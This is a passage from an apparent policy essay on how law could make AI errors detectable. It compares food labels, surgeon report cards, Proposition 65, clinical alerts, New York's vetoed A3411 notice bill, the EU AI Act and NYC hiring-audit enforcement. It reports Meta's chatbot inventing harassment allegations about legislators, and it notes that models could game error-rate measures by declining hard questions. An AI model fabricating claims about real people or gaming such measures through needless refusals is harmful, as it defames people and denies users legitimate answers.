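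Manufacturers changed their recipes in response to labels. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) estimated that labelling cut the trans fat in products by 64% and the salt by 9%. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that trans fat in the blood of white American adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. Labels don't deserve all the credit, because newspapers were covering the dangers of trans fat and New York City restricted its use in restaurants during the same period. Artificial trans fat also remained in food despite the labels, and in 2015 the FDA decided to remove its main source from the food supply.

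Manufacturers could replace trans fat with other oils without changing the taste much. Cutting salt or calories is harder because customers notice. Publishing AI error rates would probably have the same uneven effect. Developers would quickly fix easy errors, such as wrong totals that a calculator can prevent, and make slower progress on poor judgment in summaries.

A loophole also let manufacturers list trans fat as zero if a serving contained less than half a gram, so someone who ate three servings with 0.4 grams each consumed 1.2 grams from a product labelled as having none. A rule that let a developer round a small error rate down to "no errors" would mislead people who use a product thousands of times.

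### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. New York's death rate, adjusted for how sick the patients were, fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, as Hannan and colleagues reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (1994).

But surgeons can also lower their death rates by choosing their patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 ordinary patients, who each have a 1% risk of dying, and 20 very sick ones, who each have a 10% risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away half of the very sick patients, an average of 1.8 of the remaining 90 will die. The death rate falls from 2.8% to 2.0% even though the surgeon has not become any more skilled.

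Adjusting for risk helps only to the extent that the formula captures the risks the surgeon can see. If it puts the very sick patients' risk at 6% when it is really 10%, the surgeon's results are 40% worse than expected before turning anyone away and 29% worse afterwards. The surgeon therefore still gains by avoiding very sick patients.

Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed Pennsylvania doctors for a 1996 study. Of the cardiologists, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients, and 63% of the heart surgeons said they were less willing to operate on them. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those elsewhere. Surgeons in the two states shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients ended up with worse health and higher medical bills. Ho and colleagues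 summarise the study as showing that the report cards did more harm than good overall.

Few patients used the figures. In a later survey by Schneider and Epstein, only 12% of Pennsylvania bypass patients knew about the report before their operation. The reports changed surgeons' behaviour without changing many patients' choices, so disclosures that few consumers read can also change sellers' behaviour for the worse.

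AI models that decline hard questions raise the same problem as surgeons who decline high-risk patients, but the problem is easier to solve for models. A regulator can give every model the same questions and publish how many each one declined, whereas it can't send the same patients to every surgeon. Deployers would be harder to compare, because each has its own customers. If a law published the error rates of medical chatbots in use, deployers could improve their rates most easily by sending people with complicated illnesses elsewhere.

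### Proposition 65 and warning to be safe

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. The state's list now has about 900 chemicals. A business doesn't need to warn if the exposure is low enough, which for cancer means no more than one extra case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. But if someone sues, the business has to prove that the exposure is that low.

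Penalties run up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Private citizens and groups can sue, keep a quarter of the penalty, and recover their lawyers' fees. The law has no matching penalty for a needless warning, so companies warn when in doubt. Suppose a proper test costs $50,000, a lawsuit would cost $40,000 and has a 10% chance of happening, and a warning label costs $500. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $4,000, which is less than the test but more than the label, so the company adds the label without finding out whether the product is dangerous.

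Warnings then appear on so many products that they tell a buyer very little. Imagine 1,000 products, of which 50 exceed the safe level.

| Safe products that also carry the warning | Products with a warning | Chance that a product with a warning exceeds the safe level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100% |
| Half | 525 | 9.5% |
| Nine in ten | 905 | 5.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 5% |

In the last row the warning gives no information, because a product picked at random also has a 5% chance of exceeding the level. The standard text also omits the size of the exposure and of the risk. As shoppers learn to ignore the warnings, a company loses fewer sales by adding one, which encourages more warnings. In 2018 a California judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn about a chemical that forms when beans are roasted, and the state later exempted coffee because the evidence didn't show a significant cancer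 risk. Companies have also challenged some warnings as compelled speech.

Proposition 65 has had more success in changing products. Companies have removed lead from some products and solvents from others to avoid lawsuits or a frightening label. Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute interviewed people from 32 businesses for a 2024 study, and more than three quarters said the law had led them to reformulate. These were companies' own accounts, and the companies that agreed to talk may have done more than others. Still, the law seems to have worked best on companies that could avoid the warning by removing the chemical.

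An AI developer can't remove every error, so under a similar law its only option would be to label them. If users could sue over a missing flag but not over a needless one, the developer's safest policy would be to flag everything. That would amount to the general notice but cost more. A rule on flags therefore has to limit false alarms as well as missed errors.

### Alerts that doctors override

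Hospital software offers better field evidence of warning fatigue because it records what doctors do with each alert. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software checks it against the patient's allergies and other medicines, and may interrupt with a warning. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the early research and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

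Many alerts are wrong or irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied about 157,000 alerts and found that doctors overrode 53% of them. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate. The other half included warnings that the doctors should probably have followed.

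In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) tested what makes doctors less likely to accept reminders. With each extra reminder during a patient's visit, doctors became about 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But they didn't become less responsive to newly introduced alerts as the months passed. This suggests that people tire of irrelevant and repeated warnings more than of warnings in general, which is a problem for a fixed notice under every answer, but less so for a flag that appears only on some answers.

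Hospitals can get doctors to accept more drug interaction alerts by ranking the alerts by severity. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals. One showed all its interaction alerts the same way. The other blocked the most dangerous combinations, interrupted the doctor for moderate ones and displayed the rest without interrupting. Doctors at the second hospital accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, which they could not override, compared with 34% at the first. They also accepted 29% of the moderate alerts, compared with 10%. The gain on moderate alerts is encouraging because doctors at both hospitals could override those, though the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

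In the example of the 1,000 AI outputs, 90 of the 100 flags are false alarms, and many doctors would start to ignore flags at that rate. A product could interrupt the user only for flagged outputs where an error would do serious harm, such as a dose or a payment, and put a small mark beside the other flagged outputs.

### What separates success from failure

The labels that worked best shared three features. They gave people a simple measure to compare when choosing, someone other than the seller could check it, and the seller could improve it by making a better product. These features don't guarantee success. Calorie labels have the first but had little effect on buyers, and the hygiene grades had all three but haven't been shown to prevent illness. Still, the labels that failed usually lacked at least one. Proposition 65 warnings don't let buyers compare products, San Diego's inspectors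 gave nearly everyone the same grade, and surgeons found it easier to avoid high-risk patients than to improve their surgery.

The table applies the conditions to the five kinds of AI duty.

| Duty | Simple, comparable measure at the moment of choice | Independent grader | Seller able to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | No, the text is the same for every product and answer | Nothing to grade | Yes, but the notice wouldn't change |
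| Aggregate error rate | Yes when choosing a product, if all take the same test | Feasible | Yes |
| Confidence signal | Yes when reading an answer, if the signal is reliable | Only if someone audits the model's scores | On some tasks |
| Sources or working | Available at the right moment, but not a measure | The reader, if she opens them | Yes |
| Abstention or a measured standard | The reader doesn't have to compare anything | Essential | Yes, but also by declining more questions |

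A general notice that a model may make errors is the least effective kind of label. A developer that halves its error rate must still display the same notice, so the notice gives it no reason to improve. Most biscuits would probably still contain trans fat if food labels had carried only a general warning about unhealthy fats.

The aggregate error rate comes closest to the trans-fat label, and could make products better even if few users read it. But it is harder to compare than grams of fat, because people use AI for different things. Leslie raised this problem when Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) asked about extending restaurant grades to health insurers. Some customers want the cheapest insurer and others want the best care, so one grade wouldn't mean the same thing to both. Publishing error rates for each type of task would help. A deployer would also have to show the relevant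 rate where customers choose the product, since few will look for it in a technical document.

Confidence signals reach the reader at a better moment, but the model produces them for its own answers. An outside tester could compare a sample of its scores with the right answers, much as a food inspector can test whether a packet's contents match its label. The third condition rules out requiring these signals for tasks where no reliable signal exists.

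Sources depend most on the reader's effort, so Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies most strongly to them. They are more promising for lawyers and doctors, who have a professional reason to open them, than for someone asking a casual question. Abstention and measured standards, like the alerts that doctors couldn't override, depend least on readers, so they rely most on the tester.

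## What AI laws and bills have asked for

Lawmakers have mostly chosen the weaker ones among the five kinds of duty. New York's legislature passed a bill requiring a general notice, and the EU will require a declared error rate for only some systems. None of the laws and bills below would require a confidence signal on each answer.

### False stories about New York's legislators

In April 2024, a reader sent City & State, which covers New York politics, a screenshot of Meta's chatbot describing a sexual harassment scandal that never happened. Reporters then entered the names of more than a dozen state lawmakers with the words "sexual harassment", and for most of them the chatbot invented allegations, investigations and punishments (City & State, *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment*, 2024). Two of the lawmakers, Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Clyde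 Vanel, led the legislature's panels on technology. The state's attorney general wrote to Meta the next day to demand answers (City & State, 2024).

The invented stories never included links to sources. When the reporters asked directly whether someone had been accused, the chatbot often answered correctly and added background with links, so a missing link was a useful clue in these tests. Meta said it already told users in the product about possible "inaccurate or inappropriate outputs". Such a general notice would have been little comfort to the legislators, because other people were reading the false stories.

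Gonzalez and Vanel nevertheless proposed a general notice. A 2024 version passed the Senate, but the Assembly adjourned before voting on it. The Senate approved the next version 60 to 1 in March 2025, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill* (2025).

The Assembly's original text, *Warnings on generative artificial intelligence systems* (New York State Assembly, 2025), capped the annual penalty. The first amended text, A3411-A, removed the cap, and the final text, A3411-B, shortened the notice.

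| | Original, January 2025 | A3411-A, May 2025 | A3411-B, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs may be | "inaccurate and/or inappropriate" | "inaccurate and/or inappropriate" | "inaccurate" |
| Display | Conspicuous, and designed to "consistently apprise" the user | Conspicuous, and designed to "consistently apprise" the user | Clear and conspicuous |
| Maximum penalty | $25 per user or $100,000, whichever is less, per calendar year | $1,000 per user "for each instance" | $1,000 per user "for each instance" |

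A3411-B's only requirement is that the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system "clearly and conspicuously display a notice on the system's user interface" that its outputs may be inaccurate. For a chatbot with a million users, the maximum penalty rose from $100,000 a year in the original version to $1 billion for failing to notify each user once. For an office tool with 200 users, it rose from $5,000 to $200,000.

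The Assembly passed the bill on 28 January 2026 and the Senate on 9 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411* (2025). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) pointed out that it covered systems used only by businesses and gave private citizens no right to sue. It therefore didn't allow the kind of private lawsuits that encouraged needless warnings under Proposition 65. But a notice costs almost nothing to add, and the penalty had no overall limit, so companies would still have had good reason to put notices on everything.

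Many users would have noticed no change from the bill. Campbell reported that ChatGPT already displays such a notice, but that Grok, the chatbot on X, has one in its terms of service and not on the screen where people type. The bill would have made more difference to Grok and to deployers that build a model into their own products without a notice.

### Objections to two different texts

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, opposed the bill, then numbered A3411-A, in May 2025. It objected that terms such as "consistently" and "inappropriate" were undefined, and that a voice assistant might have to read out a warning before every response (CCIA, 2025). The legislature then deleted "inappropriate" and the requirement to "consistently apprise" users. But in August 2026, CCIA quoted the deleted wording and repeated its objections when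 it asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill (CCIA, *A 3411*, 2026).

Some of CCIA's other objections still applied. The final bill didn't define "inaccurate" or "conspicuously", and CCIA asked whether an "instance" meant a session, a group of prompts or a single prompt. If each prompt counted, one person who sent ten a day without seeing a notice could expose the operator to penalties of up to $3.65 million a year.

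NetChoice, another technology trade association, objected that A3411-A had vague requirements, defined AI too broadly and raised First Amendment concerns. A3411-B kept the same definition, so the objection to the definition still applied.

The American Fintech Council, which represents financial technology companies and banks, addressed the final text in *NY* (2026). It argued that a notice on every output "provides little practical guidance regarding when caution is warranted". The experiments and labels also suggest that this is the main weakness. The council predicted that some customers would ignore the notice because of warning fatigue, while others would distrust correct information about their accounts.

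This is a good argument against a general notice, but it could equally support a stronger duty to flag doubtful answers, so that customers know when to be careful. The council instead asked that any future bill exempt ordinary customer service tools that other laws already regulate.

The Business Council's *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)* raised two further problems. Accuracy means little for a tool that generates pictures or fiction. The bill also defined generative AI as "self-supervised" models, which could leave a company unsure whether the law covered its product. Self-supervised learning means training a model to predict parts of its training data, such as the next word. Developers usually follow it with other kinds of training, and a deployer may not know how its supplier trained the model.

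### The veto

Hochul announced her veto on 20 November 2026. According to Campbell, Hochul supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but thought the bill was too broad because it also covered artistic and expressive content that isn't meant to be factual. She called it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that might present "constitutional and pragmatic challenges". Netflix, the Motion Picture Association, and trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied her on the bill.

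Vanel replied that he had worked with the industry on wording flexible enough for different platforms. He hoped for a compromise in 2027 and offered to discuss the form of the disclosure with the governor.

As a compromise, the legislature could limit the notice to systems that companies offer for answering factual questions, which would meet much of Hochul's objection about artistic content.

Alston & Bird lists other recent New York laws that require disclosure when a company uses personal data to set a price by algorithm, or when an advertisement includes an AI-generated performer. These labels inform customers because they appear on only some prices and advertisements. A more useful AI bill could be selective in the same way, for example by requiring a chatbot to mark any factual claim about a named person when it has no source for the claim. In City & State's tests, such a mark would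 have appeared on every invented story.

### Declared accuracy in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires more than New York's bill, but applies those requirements to fewer systems. Articles 13 to 15 cover only high-risk AI, which includes software for sensitive decisions such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety-related AI in certain regulated products. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside these articles. Article 50 does apply to chatbots, but the European Commission explains it in terms of telling people that they are dealing with AI and marking AI-generated content, neither of which shows whether an answer is right.

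For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give an accuracy figure and describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. For example, if a provider knows that its contract-review tool does badly on scanned pages, it has to tell the deployer. Where appropriate, the provider must also report performance for specific groups of people. A single average could hide poor results for one group.

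The instructions must be both "concise" and "complete", and these requirements could be hard to reconcile. A provider worried about leaving something out has reason to write too much. Grossman feared that securities law would have the same effect.

Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The Act sets no numerical minimum, but it directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy.

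The choice of metric can change which product looks better. Suppose two systems examine skin images from 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

| | Cancers missed | Healthy patients flagged | Accuracy | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 5 | 98.5% | 50% |
| System B | 2 | 40 | 95.8% | 90% |

System A scores higher on accuracy only because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. Its provider would prefer to declare accuracy, while a hospital would also want to know the share of cancers the system finds. Even with both figures, the hospital wouldn't know how well the system's confidence scores identify its mistakes. Article 13 requires, "where applicable", information that helps deployers interpret the output. That might include a measure of how well the scores identify mistakes, but the article doesn't mention AUROC or the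 review burden.

### Human oversight in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring that errors be detectable. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, monitor them for anomalies, interpret their output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

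A confidence signal could help with all of this, but the article doesn't require one. A provider might try to meet the duty on automation bias with a paragraph in the manual, which would be little more than a general notice for professionals. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce.

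The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people and support them, but it doesn't say how long a review should take. If an employer gives a recruiter 400 AI-scored applications to review in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. Knowing about automation bias won't give her more time, and the software provider doesn't set her workload.

The Act does set a checking rule for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. This means reviewing every match the deployer wants to act on, which would be impractical for most other uses.

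### Unfinished standards and later deadlines

Companies were supposed to get the missing detail from technical standards. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted under the Act can presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

The accuracy standard is still at an early stage. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists a European draft that covered accuracy and robustness together, with comments closing in January 2026. A separate project on accuracy began on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, Germany's standards body. The new standard will contain requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI on the market, but StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as not specific to any sector, so even the finished standard may not settle how to measure accuracy in contract review or cancer screening. Portail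 Qualité in Luxembourg lists a standard for quality management under the Act as already published, so providers have a standard for organising their compliance but not yet one for measuring accuracy.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays to standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

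Some systems will be exempt for longer. A company that starts selling a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new duties as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The exemption may be short for a product that changes every few months, but it also gives a company a reason to keep selling an old design when a newer one would make fewer mistakes.

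The amending regulation also lets the Commission limit how Articles 13 to 15 apply to some products where other EU laws give equivalent protection. It weakened the duty to train staff, too. Providers and deployers once had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they need only take measures to support it. The instructions for use therefore matter more, because the people reading them may know less.

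### The US rule on hospital software

The United States set a more specific requirement for predictive software in healthcare. The federal health department certifies electronic health record software. Its 2024 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-1), required certified software to give users standard information about predictive tools, such as those that predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The requirement took effect in January 2025.

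The rule lists 31 items of information about a predictive tool, which resemble what AI researchers call a model card. They include the tool's purpose, the uses its developer cautions against, the data behind it, its measured performance and how often somebody rechecks it. If nobody has tested the tool on outside data, the software has to show that this information is unavailable, so a hospital considering the tool can see that it is missing and draw conclusions from that.

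Outside tests matter because a tool may do much worse in a new hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model from the records company Epic at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUROC, a measure of how well it separated patients with sepsis from the rest, was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

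The rule requires a records company to fill in the information only for tools it supplies. For other companies' tools, its software must let the hospital record the information, but those companies might not provide it. The information also describes the tool in general, so a doctor still doesn't know whether a particular patient's score is wrong.

In December 2025 the department proposed removing the model-card requirements as part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5. The proposal has no effect until the department issues a final rule. If the department removes the requirements, hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. Large hospitals probably would, because they have the staff to use it, but small clinics have less bargaining power and would lose more.

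### A duty to be truthful

Some researchers want the law to reduce false statements directly instead of requiring companies to warn about them. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt, Finnveden and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard doesn't require proof of intent to deceive, which would be hard to establish for a machine.

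An AI system might tell a user that a contract's notice period is 30 days when the last page changes it to 90. This answer is a negligent falsehood if a comparable system would have found the amendment, but probably not if the user never supplied the last page. The standard would become stricter as AI improved, because systems could recognise more of their own mistakes.

Evans and colleagues suggest that institutions could test systems before release and judge disputed statements afterwards. A system could comply by expressing uncertainty or declining to answer, so this proposal is close to a measured standard with abstention. It has the same weakness, because a system can avoid falsehoods by saying very little. Evans and colleagues also recognise that a body with the power to decide what counts as true could use that power for censorship.

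*Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) warns about "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers with subtle inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. One such answer may do little harm, but millions could gradually damage science, education and public knowledge. Users are least likely to notice these errors, and nobody has much reason to sue because the harm is spread over many people.

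"Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?" finds that European law contains only limited duties to tell the truth, in particular sectors. The paper proposes extending a duty to language model providers, who would work out how to align models with the truth through open, democratic processes. This answers part of the worry about censorship but makes the duty slower to define, and a court deciding whether a summary omitted something important can't wait for a public consultation.

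A duty to be truthful is easiest to apply where a profession already agrees on the right answers, such as whether a court case exists or what a drug's maximum dose is. It would be much harder to apply to history or politics, where people disagree about which simplifications are misleading.

### Whether lawmakers can write a workable duty

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues examine four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argue that lawyers sometimes propose technically impossible rules, while computer scientists propose solutions that institutions can't carry out or the law forbids.

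They distinguish a mismatch, in which a rule doesn't address the harm that prompted it, from a conflict of values, in which serving one aim damages another. New York's bill is a good example of a mismatch because it responded to defamatory stories about legislators by requiring a notice to other people. A duty to abstain from answering involves a conflict of values because models that give fewer wrong answers usually give fewer right ones too.

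Guha and colleagues also ask who in government would enforce a rule, how to keep its scope from growing too broad, and which metrics could define a trustworthy system when experts disagree about them. All three problems have since appeared. The EU postponed its requirements partly because standards and authorities weren't ready, and Hochul vetoed a notice requirement that would have covered fiction.

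Some disclosure duties may still be feasible. HTI-1 covered one kind of tool in one industry and called for measures that developers already knew how to calculate. The EU tried to write general requirements for everything from hiring to medical devices, then needed standards to explain them. Lawmakers would probably do better to start with a few tasks and add others once people know how to measure them. That would not settle whether a regulator could verify the results.

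### What the First Amendment allows

In the United States, even a workable duty could be unconstitutional. Courts usually treat a law that forces a private party to make a statement as a serious restriction on free speech. Such a law must often be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a test called strict scrutiny that few laws pass.

The Supreme Court made an exception in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court ruled that Ohio could require him to mention the costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several appeals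 courts have since accepted purposes other than preventing deception. In 2014, for example, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a rule requiring meat labels to show the country of origin.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against two disclosure requirements that California had placed on pregnancy centres. The first made licensed centres, many of which opposed abortion, post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court found that the *Zauderer* exception didn't apply, because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own, and abortion is a controversial subject. The second made unlicensed centres disclose that they had no licence. This disclosure was factual, but the Court found the requirement unjustified and unduly burdensome, because California hadn't shown that people were being misled, and an advertisement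 might have needed a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. The Court added that it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

The litigation over acrylamide, the chemical behind the coffee warnings, shows that a warning can be literally correct and still mislead. California listed acrylamide as a chemical known to cause cancer mainly because of animal studies, while studies of people who ate it in food hadn't shown a clear risk. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld a temporary ban on new lawsuits over missing warnings, in a case brought by the California Chamber of Commerce. In 2025 a federal judge made the ban permanent for cancer warnings about acrylamide in food. An ordinary shopper would take the warning to mean that eating the product was known to cause cancer in people, but scientists disagreed about whether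 it did.

CCIA told Hochul that courts allow compulsory warnings only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible", as it is for cigarettes. The meat labels are a counterexample, and so is New York's notice about algorithmic pricing, which a federal district court upheld. That ruling was under appeal when Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026) described it.

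But the industry won in Colorado, where a federal judge blocked the state's warnings about social media in 2025. NetChoice (2026) cited that decision when it challenged a similar Minnesota law. Colorado has appealed, and eighteen attorneys general from both parties support the state, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026).

### Which duties would survive

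A notice that a chatbot's answers may be inaccurate has a better chance in court than a social media warning. People disagree about how much social media harms children, but even Meta tells users that its AI can be wrong. The notice is also short and concerns the company's own product. Hochul was right to worry about fiction, though, because accuracy has no clear meaning there and a court could find the notice unjustified. A narrower version of A3411-B would probably survive, but the notice helps users less than the other duties would.

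An aggregate error rate is factual if it comes from a fixed test, but the acrylamide case suggests that the wording would matter. Suppose a developer has to tell everyone that its model is "wrong 20% of the time", based on a test that uses only very hard questions. This could be badly misleading, because a typical user would take it to mean that one in five of their own answers is wrong. "Wrong on 20% of a set of difficult contract questions" is safer. The law should also let the developer add an explanation, as long as the figure remains easy to find.

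Requiring confidence signals carries more constitutional risk. A confidence score on a drug dose could count as factual information about how reliably the product works, but a score on an answer about abortion or a war might look like a forced opinion on a controversial subject. California's acrylamide warning failed because it misled people, so a court could also reject a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Both the constitutional argument and the measurements suggest that lawmakers should require confidence signals only for tasks where tests have shown that they work.

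Requiring sources does not force the developer to judge its own answer, but a court might still find the requirement unduly burdensome for casual conversation. The FDA's approach to clinical software looks legally safer because a developer can choose regulation instead. HTI-1 similarly let companies sell health records software without certification, although many hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid losing Medicare money.

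A duty to abstain may be the hardest to defend under the First Amendment. It forbids some statements instead of requiring one, so the government couldn't rely on *Zauderer*. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat false statements as unprotected simply because they are false. A general duty of truthfulness would run into the same problem. Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, but the government would have a stronger case for regulating software that works as a medical device or carries out transactions than for regulating a chatbot that discusses history.

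Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by changing who gets the information. A government department can write a measurable standard into its own purchasing contracts. A law could also require developers to give test results to business customers rather than to the public. Courts may still treat this disclosure requirement as compelled speech, but requiring technical figures for a hospital buying software is easier to defend than requiring a slogan on every user's screen.

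### Federal pressure on state laws

State duties also face federal opposition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then sought to limit state regulation by executive order. Matsui (2025), a Democratic member of Congress, opposed the plan in November. She cited Utah as an example of how quickly states adapt. The state passed a law requiring some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI and updated it a year later to cover mental health chatbots.

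Trump signed the order in December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome, including any that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

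An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. To override one, the federal government needs a court ruling, an act of Congress, or a valid rule from an agency with power over the subject, and it is doubtful that the communications commission has that power over AI models. But a state that passes a notice law now has to expect a lawsuit from the federal government as well as from NetChoice, and a narrow duty backed by good evidence is much more likely to survive one than a broad duty.

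A national standard could help users. Developers sell the same model in every state, and 50 different error rates would be expensive to produce and hard to compare. If the standard required results for particular tasks, it could help buyers more than New York's notice would have. If it required only a general notice and blocked the states from asking for more, developers would have only the least useful of the five duties.

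## Whether a detectability rule can be enforced

To enforce any of these duties, state or federal, a regulator has to establish that a disclosure exists, that it is true, and that it lets users find errors. An inspector can check for an on-screen notice in a minute, but checking an error rate can take thousands of expert judgements, and checking a confidence signal can take more.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

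New York City was the first place to make companies publish test results for commercial AI. Its Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

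Local Law 144's audits measure bias rather than mistakes, but the duty to publish their results resembles a duty to publish an error rate. An auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though the law sets no minimum.

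For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software and let its score count for 40% of each decision. The law applies to the one that gives interviews and CVs 30% each, but not to the one that gives interviews 45% and CVs 15%.

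When Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool isn't covered, an uncertainty the researchers call "null compliance." Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched again in late 2024 and found 44 public reports covering 116 audits, but found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

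The published results also look too good. *Null Compliance* found only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but people in the auditing industry told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Not posting can be rational, because the penalty for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio could be used against the employer in a more expensive discrimination case.

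### What the city's own checks missed

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but applicants rarely know whether software has scored them, let alone whether the law covers it. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's commissioner told the city council that few complaints had arrived. She added that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to make up for this.

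New York's state comptroller published an audit of the department's work in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), when the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

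The comptroller's staff worked from the same published audits as the department, so the department could have found most of what it missed. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that the department also did not consistently use the technical help available from another city office. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Under a new commissioner it has more money, more staff and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, including over algorithmic decisions.

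Connecticut's law, which draws on New York's and takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of bias audits. Notices will be easier to check, but applicants will learn less from them.

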